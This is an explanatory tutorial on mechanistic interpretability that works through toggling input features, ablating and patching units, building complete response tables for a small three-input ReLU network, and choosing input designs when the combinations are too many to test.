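# Finding what a network's units do by toggling inputs and removing units

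## Two questions: what a unit responds to and what the output needs it for

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of small computing elements called units. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what each unit is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

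Researchers can study what a unit does by changing the input and watching the unit, or by removing the unit and watching the output. In a very small network they can do both for every possible case, but the number of cases doubles with each additional unit or on/off property of the input, so complete testing soon becomes impossible. Both experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

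### Units, weights and activations

A unit is one internal element whose value an experimenter can read and replace. Most often it is a neuron. A neuron takes the values from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight (a number that training has fixed), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. What comes out is the unit's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

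ReLU(0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = ReLU(0.666) = 0.666

Another unit in the example has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0, but a sum of −0.001 would also give 0. An activation of 0 therefore doesn't show how close a unit is to firing.

Some later experiments use language models, where the unit is sometimes an attention head. Current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An attention head is a component that copies information from some positions in the sequence to others. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize" as the next word.

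Those experiments also need a measure of how well the model is doing, usually the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. For example, after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

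### Toggling, ablation and patching

An input feature is a property of the input that the experimenter can set, usually to 0 or 1, such as whether a pixel is dark or a word is present. Toggling a feature means starting from a baseline input, changing that feature while holding the others fixed, and recording how each unit's activation changes. Suppose the three incoming values in the worked example are the network's inputs. Setting the third to zero lowers the unit's activation from 0.666 to 0.060, while setting the second to zero instead raises it only to 0.674. At this baseline, the unit's activation depends strongly on the third input and barely on the second. A unit's response table lists its activation for every combination of features, so a network with three on/off inputs has eight rows per table.

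Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The simplest replacement is zero. The alternative is the unit's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. The choice can matter a good deal, because zeroing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing, while setting it to its average may change the output.

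Activation patching replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. To find where a model handles landmarks, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest saving its activations on "The Louvre is in", substituting some of them while it runs on "The Colosseum is in", and measuring how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the patch tests only what differs between them, whereas ablating the same unit would remove all the information it carries.

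The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failing prompt into the successful one tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it. Neither result implies the other, and patching and removal can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an idealised case in which patching one component is enough to flip a decision, but removing any one component moves the decision only halfway to flipping.

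The literature uses "ablation" and "patching" loosely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation and lists six choices that experimenters must state for their results to be interpretable, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether the intervention destroys or restores a signal. Keeping the terms separate is safer, because an ablated unit carries no information about the current input, while a patched unit carries information about a different input.

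A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that someone claims produces a given behaviour. An example would be the head and the neuron that complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The obvious test is to ablate or patch everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains.

### Response and contribution

Toggling an input feature can show that it changes a unit, but not that the unit changes the output. Suppose the output is a plain weighted sum of the units before it, including the earlier unit with an activation of 0.666. That unit contributes 1.998 to the output if its outgoing weight is 3, and nothing if the weight is 0. Turning off the third input lowers the unit's activation from 0.666 to 0.060 in both cases, so toggling can't distinguish them. Zeroing the unit can, because the output falls by 1.998 in the first case and doesn't change in the second.

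Ablation, by contrast, shows how much the output depends on a unit but not what the unit responds to. Removing any unit that reaches 0.666 on this input and feeds the output with a weight of 3 lowers the output by 1.998, whatever the unit's incoming weights are. One such unit might respond to the third input and another to the first. Repeating the removal on many inputs would give some hints, since the drop varies with the unit's activation, but that would involve toggling inputs as well.

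Toggling an input and watching only the output reveals little about what a particular unit does. The input affects the output through every unit at once, and the total change does not show which units carried the effect. A claim about a unit's role therefore needs evidence of both what activates the unit and how its activity affects the output.

An early demonstration is the network in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), which had 27 hidden units (units between input and output) and was trained on 2,000 images of smoothly shaded surfaces to report how each surface curved. Most of the hidden units came to respond to oriented patterns of light and dark, as do the cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists commonly took for edge detectors. Anyone who had recorded only these responses would have wrongly called the units edge detectors, since the training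 images had no sharp edges. The outgoing connections gave a better account of what the units did. Some units fed the outputs for the direction of curvature, and others fed the outputs that separate convex surfaces from concave ones. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) called this outgoing pattern the unit's "projective field" and argued that function is hard to deduce from responses alone. Lehky and Sejnowski inferred the units' roles from connection strengths, which is weaker evidence than removing the units would be.

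The same mistake is easy to make in language models. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from text that activated them. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored best. The explanations were poor even as descriptions of what the neurons responded to. The neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted their explanations. One labelled "days of the week", for example, did not fire on a "Thursday". The explanations also covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired.

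Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used these neurons for the concepts in their labels. On prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a "years" neuron's activation with the one it had on a different year and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that it did. This weakens the case that the label describes what that neuron is for, but the model could still store years somewhere, because swapping one neuron can miss a concept that many neurons share.

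Because single neurons in large models often mix unrelated concepts, many researchers now study the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of values, most of them zero. An experimenter can read and replace each of these values, so each one is a unit in the sense used here. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored such units in Google's Gemma 2 models twice, using the list of tokens that each unit's outgoing weights favour most. The input score is the share of the unit's top-activating tokens that appear on that list. The output score is the rise in the listed tokens' probability when the experimenter amplifies the unit. High values on both rarely occurred together:

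| Where in the network | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers (first half) | High | Near zero |
| Middle layers | Low | Low |
| Later layers (last third) | Near zero | High |
| Example: a unit in layer 8 active on "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| Example: a unit in layer 22 that promotes "hair" | 0 | 0.81 |

When Arad and colleagues forced the "primary" unit to a high value, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". The model mentioned hair in fluent sentences when they set the "hair" unit to a suitable strength.

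Sometimes what activates a unit and how it affects the output together reveal a role that neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that becomes active on sentences about business competition and, when amplified, pushes the model towards the concept of war. Combining the two shows that the unit promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Across four models, descriptions based on both kinds of evidence were generally best at predicting both what activates a unit and how it affects the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, amplified units that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the text that activated them. One model switched to a contemplative voice and another began to write as "we", effects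 that the label predicted poorly even though it described when the units were active fairly well.

These last three studies amplify units instead of removing them. Amplification shows what a unit can do to the output when its value is unusually high, but the network may never rely on that unit. Only removing the unit can show whether the network relies on it.

The result of a removal experiment depends on which output one measures. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that "cat neurons", active only for pictures of cats, mattered no more to overall accuracy than neurons with no obvious preference. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that selectivity predicts a unit's importance reasonably well when accuracy is measured on specific classes. Feucht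 and Bau cite an example in which removing one "snow" unit from a scene classifier cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept that the link exists but call it relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that the conflict may come from removing units one at a time.

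### Where the two methods come from

Both experiments are older than artificial networks. Recording a single cell while varying what an animal sees became a standard method with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In 1958 they showed a cat spots of light and dark, but the neurons in its visual cortex did not respond. After several hours on one cell, they slid in another dot and the cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun", as *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel. They published their early results in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959). Cells of this type turned out to respond more strongly to oriented bars and edges than to spots.

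Removal goes back further. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens cut out parts of animals' brains and noted what the animals could no longer do. Animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*. In the 1860s, Paul Broca tied the loss of speech in a patient known as "Tan" to damage in the left frontal lobe. The case became famous, but *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* records later objections that the damage was extensive and that Tan had had epilepsy since youth.

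Flourens's rival Franz Joseph Gall had already raised a valid general objection to removal experiments. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he asked how anyone could remove one part without affecting its neighbours, and he denied that a lost function shows the missing part was solely responsible for it.

An artificial network avoids Gall's practical difficulty. *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out that lesions in patients have poorly defined borders and may spread over several functional regions, and that the brain may reorganise around them. In a network, the experimenter can overwrite one number without changing any other unit's weights, then restore the network exactly by putting the number back. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers can record every unit at once, on any input, with all the connections known. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes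 that measurement noise, which shapes much of the method in neuroscience, is also absent.

Gall's logical difficulty remains, because removing a part cleanly does not show that the part did the job alone. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) note in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that disabling every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, gave a misleading picture of the chip.

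### The order of work

For a small network, a sensible sequence runs as follows.

1. Define the input features and the baseline input, and choose the output measure. A unit that looks useless for overall accuracy may be essential for one class.
2. Toggle the features and record every unit's activation, for all combinations if there are few enough.
3. State a proposed role for each unit before removing anything, covering both what activates it and what it should do to the output. A prediction made in advance can fail.
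4. Ablate each unit alone and record the drop in the output, its single effect.
5. Ablate units in combination and compare each joint effect with the sum of the single effects. One unit may have been covering for another.
6. Look for rival explanations: other accounts of the network that fit the same response tables and the same removals equally well.

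## Toggling every input combination in a small network

Building complete response tables for a small network and turning them into rules takes five steps.

1. Choose the input features and decide what 0 and 1 mean for each.
2. List every combination, 2^n of them for n features.
3. Run the network on each combination, recording every unit's activation as well as the output.
4. Write the simplest rule that fits each unit's column.
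5. Check the rule against the unit's weights.

### A network with three inputs

The network below has three inputs (x1, x2 and x3), three units and one output (y). It is a constructed example with whole-number weights to keep the arithmetic easy.

u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

u2 = ReLU(x3)

u3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = u1 + u3

The −1 in u3 is a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before applying ReLU. The complete response table is:

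| x1 | x2 | x3 | u1 | u2 | u3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

u1 is active only in rows 100 and 101. Both have x1 on and x2 off, but x3 is off in one and on in the other, so x3 has no effect on u1. The rule for u1 is therefore "x1 and not x2". By the same reasoning, u3's rule is "x1 and x2", and u2's is "x3".

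The output is 1 on exactly the four rows where x1 is 1, so y equals x1. No single unit follows that rule. When x1 is on, the output comes from u1 if x2 is off and from u3 if x2 is on. Someone searching the units for input detectors would find none for x1, but would find a perfect x3 detector in u2, which has no connection to the output.

The output column alone would not reveal any of this, because very different units can produce it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a recipe that works for any on/off function. Each row of the table gets one hidden unit that is active only on that row, and the output adds up the units whose rows should give 1. For this example the recipe needs eight hidden units, four of which feed the output. The resulting network gives the same y on every row, but none of its units behaves like u1, u2 or u3.

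### Checking a rule against the weights

The weights can confirm a rule and sometimes provide more information than the table. Unit u1 has weights of 1, −1 and 0 on x1, x2 and x3, so its sum is above zero only when x1 is on and x2 is off. The zero weight also shows that x3 cannot affect u1 on any input, while the table shows this only for the eight inputs tested.

The weights also show how close a silent unit is to firing, which can't be determined from its activation of 0 alone. The sum inside u3 is −1 when x1 and x2 are both off, but exactly 0 when one of them is on. If the bias were −0.9 instead of −1, u3 would output 0.1 when only one feature was on and still be silent when both were off.

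The activation function matters as much as the weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) includes a neuron that computes A + B − C − 1 and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. On 0/1 inputs, it is active whenever at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true. If ReLU replaces the step function and the weights stay the same, the neuron is active only when A and B are 1 and C is 0.

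A step unit outputs only 0 or 1, so a logical rule describes it completely. A ReLU unit can output other values; for example, ReLU(x1 + x2) gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four combinations of x1 and x2. The rule "x1 or x2" describes when this unit is active, but omits that its output is twice as large with both features on as with only one.

You can often still read the rule from a trained network's weights, though they are rarely whole numbers. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 on/off inputs and 16 hidden units. They divided the inputs into eight pairs, and the correct output was 1 whenever both inputs in at least one pair were on. They then sorted the columns of the weight matrix to put paired inputs side by side, instead of running all 65,536 rows of the full response table.

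In the sorted weights, each pair of inputs had positive weights to its own set of hidden units. Inputs 3 and 11, for instance, shared six such units. These units compute much the same thing as u3, but each has a different bias after training.

In this case Adler and colleagues already knew the pairs. They then tried to recover pairs from the weights alone. They took the absolute value of every first-layer weight and matched each input to the input whose column was most similar. This found nearly every pair in networks with enough training data to learn the task well. The method is specific to formulas of this simple type.

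Weights are harder to interpret when many features share the same units, because some connections between features are then only by-products of the sharing. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these connections as a central problem in moving from explaining single examples to describing a whole model.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A common shortcut is to toggle one feature at a time from a single baseline input. In the three-input network this takes four runs instead of eight, but the findings depend on the baseline:

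| Baseline (x1, x2, x3) | Features that change u1 | Features that change u3 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x1 | None |
| 100 | x1 and x2 | x2 |
| 010 | None | x1 |
| 111 | x2 | x1 and x2 |

When we toggle single inputs from 000, u1 looks like an x1 detector and u3 looks dead. From 111, u3 responds to x1 and x2, while u1 responds only to x2, switching on when x2 goes off. These measurements are all correct, but it would be a mistake to report any of them as the unit's rule.

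If a unit requires several conditions at once, single toggles reveal all of them only from a baseline where the unit is active, because breaking any one condition then switches it off. That is why 100 works for u1 and 111 works for u3. If a unit needs only one of several features, an inactive baseline works instead. Toggling any feature from 000 changes the output of ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3), but a step unit with the rule "x1 or x2 or x3" would not respond to any single toggle from 111.

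*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one factor at a time as the most popular way to test mathematical models, despite its known shortcomings. Saltelli (2016) warns that this method can miss important factors entirely, and calculates that with ten factors it leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations of values unexplored. With ten on/off features, a baseline and ten single toggles cover 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

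Interpretability researchers also use the shortcut, often because they have no alternative. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied small networks with 512 input features. They turned on each feature with the other 511 at zero and recorded every hidden unit's activation. They scored each unit by dividing its largest activation by the sum of its activations over all 512 inputs. A unit that fires for only one feature scores 1, and a unit that fires equally for two scores 0.5.

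u1 would get a perfect score of 1 on this measure, since x1 is the only feature that can activate it by itself. The score would not reflect that x2 can switch u1 off. That omission would matter more for a network meant to combine features than it does for Jermyn and colleagues' main task, which was to recover each feature separately.

### Main effects and interactions

With the full table, one can average over baselines instead of choosing one. A feature's main effect on a unit is the change in the unit's activation when the feature goes from 0 to 1, averaged over all settings of the other features. Turning on x1 raises u1 by 1 when x2 is off and doesn't change it when x2 is on, so the main effect is 0.5. Turning on x1 raises u3 by 1 only when x2 is on, so its main effect on u3 is also 0.5.

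The main effect of x1 therefore can't distinguish u1 from u3. The interaction between x1 and x2 can. It measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other:

interaction = (u₁₁ − u₁₀) − (u₀₁ − u₀₀)

Here u₁₀ is the unit's activation when x1 is on and x2 is off, and likewise for the rest. For u1 the interaction is (0 − 1) − (0 − 0) = −1. For u3 it is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +1. A negative value means that turning on both features adds less than the sum of what each adds alone, and a positive value means that it adds more. The full set of results is:

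| | u1 | u2 | u3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Main effect of x2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Main effect of x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction of x1 and x2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Because y is the sum of u1 and u3, each entry in the y column is the sum of the entries for u1 and u3. The two main effects of x1 add up to 1, while the two main effects of x2 cancel, as do the two interactions. Algebra gives the same result. On 0/1 inputs, u1 equals x1 − x1x2 and u3 equals x1x2, so their sum is x1, which doesn't depend on x2 even though both units do.

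Some textbooks scale the interaction differently. Statistics notes from Purdue University divide it by two, which would give −0.5 and +0.5 here, so published numbers may not be comparable unless they use the same definition.

Geneticists face the same problem when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) mark each position in a genetic sequence as 0 (normal) or 1 (mutated) and compare two ways of describing the results. The first measures every effect from a single reference state. For u1, with 000 as the reference, x1 has an effect of 1, x2 has an effect of 0, and the interaction is −1. The second averages each effect over all backgrounds, as in the table above. With complete data, either description can be converted into the other. Poelwijk and colleagues suggest that the averaged version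 may be the most informative about a system as a whole.

An absence of pairwise interactions doesn't rule out interactions among three or more features. A unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) is active only when all three features are on. Measured from 000, every single-feature effect and every pairwise interaction is zero, and the unit is active only in the eighth row, 111. Averaging over the settings of the other features does detect it, giving a main effect of 0.25 for each feature and an interaction of 0.5 for each pair.

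The main effects above give every input combination equal weight, but we could instead weight each combination by how often it occurs in real inputs. If x2 is on in only 10% of real inputs, whether or not x1 is on, the average effect of x1 becomes 0.9 on u1 and 0.1 on u3. This weighting is better for describing what the units usually do, while equal weights are better for describing what they compute.

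### What a complete table can miss

A table of every 0/1 combination doesn't show how the network behaves for inputs between 0 and 1. If x1 and x2 are both 0.5, the sums inside u1 and u3 are both 0, so y is 0, not the 0.5 given by the rule "y equals x1". The output can also depend on x2, which has no effect on it in the table. With x1 fixed at 0.5, y falls from 0.5 to 0 as x2 rises from 0 to 0.5, then returns to 0.5 as x2 rises to 1.

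The reason is that ReLU units match ordinary logic only at the corners, where every input is 0 or 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) relates these networks to Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1) and "not x" has the value 1 − x. These rules give the formulas for u3, "x1 and x2", and u1, "x1 and not x2". In ordinary logic, one of those two statements must be true whenever x1 is true, but in Łukasiewicz logic both can have the value 0 when x1 has the value 0.5.

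Other units would fit the same table but behave differently on inputs between 0 and 1. *The Transformer Cookbook* notes that a network can also compute "x and y" as the smaller of the two values. Replacing u1 with min(x1, 1 − x2) and u3 with min(x1, x2) leaves all eight rows unchanged, but at the midpoint each unit now gives 0.5 and the output is 1 instead of 0.

If an input can take intermediate values, as the brightness of a pixel can, the experimenter should test some of them too. This isn't necessary for inputs that are only ever on or off, such as the presence of a word. *A neural network model of perception and reasoning* (2020) trained a network on all 16 on/off functions of two inputs, then fed it intermediate values and measured how far each output was from the correct answer for the nearest on/off combination. In the three-input network, the output is 0.2 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4,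 but 1 at the nearest on/off combination.

Some combinations in a complete table may never occur in real data. If x1 means "the photo was taken at noon" and x2 means "the photo was taken at midnight", an experimenter can set both to 1 even though no real photo would. Training would not have shaped the network's behaviour on those rows, so a rule that relies on them may describe accidental behaviour. But if the experimenter leaves them out, u3 is always 0, and "x1" fits u1 just as well as "x1 and not x2".

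A table built from a dataset has gaps wherever the data lacks an input combination. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) builds its tables by running real samples through a network, and notes that some rows can appear many times and others not at all. The gaps can be large even when the experimenter generates the data. Adler and colleagues trained their 16-input network on examples with two to six inputs on. Only 14,876 of the 65,536 possible combinations (about 23%) meet that condition.

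The hardest problem to notice is a feature that the experimenter never listed. Suppose u2 were ReLU(x3 − x4), where x4 is a property that the experimenter unknowingly fixed at 0 as part of the baseline. The table would be complete for three features and the rule "x3" would fit all eight rows, but turning on x4 would keep the unit at 0. The weights help here, because a nonzero weight on an unlisted input suggests that the table is missing a feature.

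Listing the right feature at the wrong level of detail causes similar trouble. Feucht and Bau discuss the possibility that a small language model has one unit for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate units for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. An experimenter who toggled only "capital letters" would get different results for each of the larger model's units depending on which capitalised text they used.

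### Units that respond to several features

So far each unit has had a short rule. Many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call them polysemantic. The simplest example has two features, a and b, and two units that pass on their sums without a ReLU:

v1 = a + b

v2 = a − b

| a | b | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
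| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Turning on a changes (v1, v2) by (1, 1), and turning on b changes it by (1, −1). Both features change both units, so neither unit represents a or b alone. We can still recover both features, since a is half of v1 + v2 and b is half of v1 − v2. Each feature corresponds to a combination of units, which researchers call a direction. The two directions are at right angles, so reading one feature doesn't pick up any of the other.

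Adding a ReLU turns the −1 in the third row into 0, so v2 becomes active only for "a and not b", the same rule as u1. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that functions like ReLU are why single units deserve attention in some layers. Without such a function, one could mix the units in a layer and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect any single unit to mean anything. Applying a function to each unit separately gives some reason to expect features to line up with units, though they often don't.

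Elhage and colleagues studied what happens when a network has more features than units to hold them. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of hidden values and then rebuild the original, using a ReLU at the output. In one experiment, five features had to pass through two hidden values. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely on, it kept more than two by letting their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues called superposition. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks.

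A case small enough to tabulate appears in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the research that followed. Two on/off features share a single hidden value, h = f1 − f2. The network reads f1 back as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h):

| f1 | f2 | h | f1 as read back | f2 as read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
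| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are on, because h is then the same as when both are off. Toggling one feature at a time from 00 would miss this error. If each feature is on independently with probability p, the network recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variation, which rises from 89% when p is 0.1 to 99% when p is 0.01. Without the ReLU, the best possible readout recovers only 50%, however rare the features are.

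Shi and colleagues adopt a definition under which features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and their values can still be recovered accurately. The units v1 and v2 are polysemantic, but their features are not in superposition because their directions are at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise warns that finding polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition caused them.

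Adler and colleagues trained a 16-input network with 16 hidden units for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own unit. Instead, one unit responded to four different pairs. It also responded to inputs 3 and 4 together, which belong to different pairs and should not count. The network still got the right answer because inputs 3 and 4 shared only two positively connected units, compared with six for a true pair, and another unit with a negative connection to the output lowered the total. Adler and colleagues suspect that training produces mixed units because overlapping sets of units can solve the task in far more ways than separate ones can, but they have not proved it.

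Jermyn and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, can affect whether units respond to one feature or many. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on the same task, changing only the learning rate, and all the networks performed equally well. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one unit that responded only to that feature. In those with low learning rates, many units responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues recorded how these mixed units responded to each feature alone and how the responses changed when several features were on, but could not work out what the units were computing.

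## Choosing inputs when there are too many combinations

A full response table takes 2^n runs for n on/off features:

| Features | Runs | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 millionths of a second |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 1 second |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10^15 | About 36 years |
| 784 | About 10^236 | About 3 × 10^222 years |

The last row is for an image of only 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels. Even a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time. Beyond 30 features or so, the experimenter has to choose which inputs to run. The number of inputs needed depends on the unit's rule as well as on n.

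### How often a random input triggers a unit

Suppose a unit fires only when r particular features take set values. In the three-input network, u1 is such a unit with r = 2, since it needs x1 on and x2 off. If the experimenter sets every feature by tossing a coin, all r conditions hold with probability 2^−r, whatever the other features do. The chance that N random inputs all fail to trigger the unit is (1 − 2^−r)^N. Setting that to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the unit fire at least once:

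N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 2^−r)

| Conditions (r) | Chance per random input | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95 |
| 10 | 0.098% | About 3,070 |
| 20 | 0.000095% | About 3.1 million |

The number of random inputs needed doesn't depend on the number of features. A unit with three conditions takes 23 random inputs whether the network has 50 features or 784.

Once the unit fires, the experimenter can use that input as the baseline and toggle each feature once. The unit's conditions are the features whose toggling stops it from firing. With 50 features and three conditions, the procedure takes about 23 + 50 = 73 runs, compared with 1.1 × 10^15 for the full table. With 784 features, it takes about 807 runs.

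It makes sense to try both coin tosses and real inputs, because each can find some units faster. Suppose each feature is on in only 10% of real inputs, independently of the others. A unit that needs three features on then fires on 0.1% of real inputs, and the search takes 2,995 runs instead of the 23 it takes with coin tosses. But a unit that needs one feature on and nine off fires on 3.9% of real inputs, compared with 0.098% of inputs chosen by coin toss.

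If the unit never fires, the search can't distinguish a dead unit from one with many conditions.

### When toggling from a firing input fails

The shortcut assumes that the unit has a single set of conditions and needs all of them. If any one of several features is enough, as for the earlier step unit "x1 or x2 or x3", toggling one back may not change the unit's output. The experimenter then has to start from an input on which the unit is silent.

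No single baseline is enough for "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)". If only the first pair is on, toggling reveals x1 and x2 but not x3 and x4, and if both pairs are on, it reveals nothing. A random firing input exposes each pair with probability 3/7 and neither with probability 1/7, so seven firing inputs give a 96% chance of finding both. With 50 features, finding those seven inputs and toggling every feature in each takes about 366 runs on average, since 7 in 16 random inputs trigger this unit. That is still a small number of runs, but only an experimenter who suspects a second pair would keep going after finding the first.

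Toggling one input at a time can also identify the right features but suggest the wrong rule. For example, one unit might fire only when x1, x2 and x3 are all on, and another when an odd number of them are on. Both units fire on 111 and stop firing if any one of the three is turned off. Turning off two separates the rules, because only the second unit fires on 100. A general check is to fix the features in the proposed rule, randomise all the others, and see whether the unit still behaves as the rule predicts.

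### Designs for more complicated rules

The simplest improvement on a single baseline is to use several. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) recommends a "radial design", which picks a random baseline, changes one feature at a time from that baseline, and repeats this from other random baselines. Ten baselines with 50 features take 510 runs.

Each feature then has ten measured effects instead of one. If they differ, the feature interacts with at least one other, although the design doesn't identify which. The average effect alone can be misleading. In the odd-number unit, turning on a feature raises the activation for half of the baselines and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, so the average is close to zero even though the feature always matters. Averaging the absolute values of the effects avoids this.

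Using several baselines doesn't help much when a rule has many conditions. If a unit responds only when r conditions all hold, toggling one of them changes the unit only if the other r − 1 hold, and the probability of that at a random baseline is 2^−(r−1). Testing from ten random baselines misses a given condition 5.6% of the time when r is 3 and 98% when r is 10.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and one of their solutions is the covering array. This is a list of inputs in which every group of t features takes every possible combination of values at least once. For three on/off features and t = 2, the four inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 are enough, because any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the three-input network, every unit fires on at least one of these inputs. u1 fires on 101, u3 on 110, and u2 on both 011 and 101. A unit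 that fires only when all three features are on would be missed, because 111 isn't in the list.

The saving grows with the number of features. A tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2019), uses ten on/off features as its example. They have 1,024 combinations but only 120 groups of three, and each run tests one setting of every group. According to NIST, the number of runs needed to cover every group of t features is proportional to v^t log n, where n is the number of features and v is the number of values each can take. The number of runs therefore grows slowly as features are added but quickly as the groups get larger. Covering every group of ten on/off features takes at least 1,024 runs, because each group has 1,024 settings and each run tests only one of them.

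Random inputs also cover small groups of features quickly. Each setting of three features is absent from N random inputs with probability (7/8)^N. With 50 features there are 156,800 such settings, and adding up the probabilities shows that 113 random inputs include all of them at least 95% of the time. With 784 features, 175 inputs are enough. Inputs that include all the settings trigger every unit that has a single set of up to three conditions, whereas the 23 runs calculated earlier give a 95% chance of triggering any particular one of these units. Finding out what the conditions are still requires toggling features from an input that makes the unit fire.

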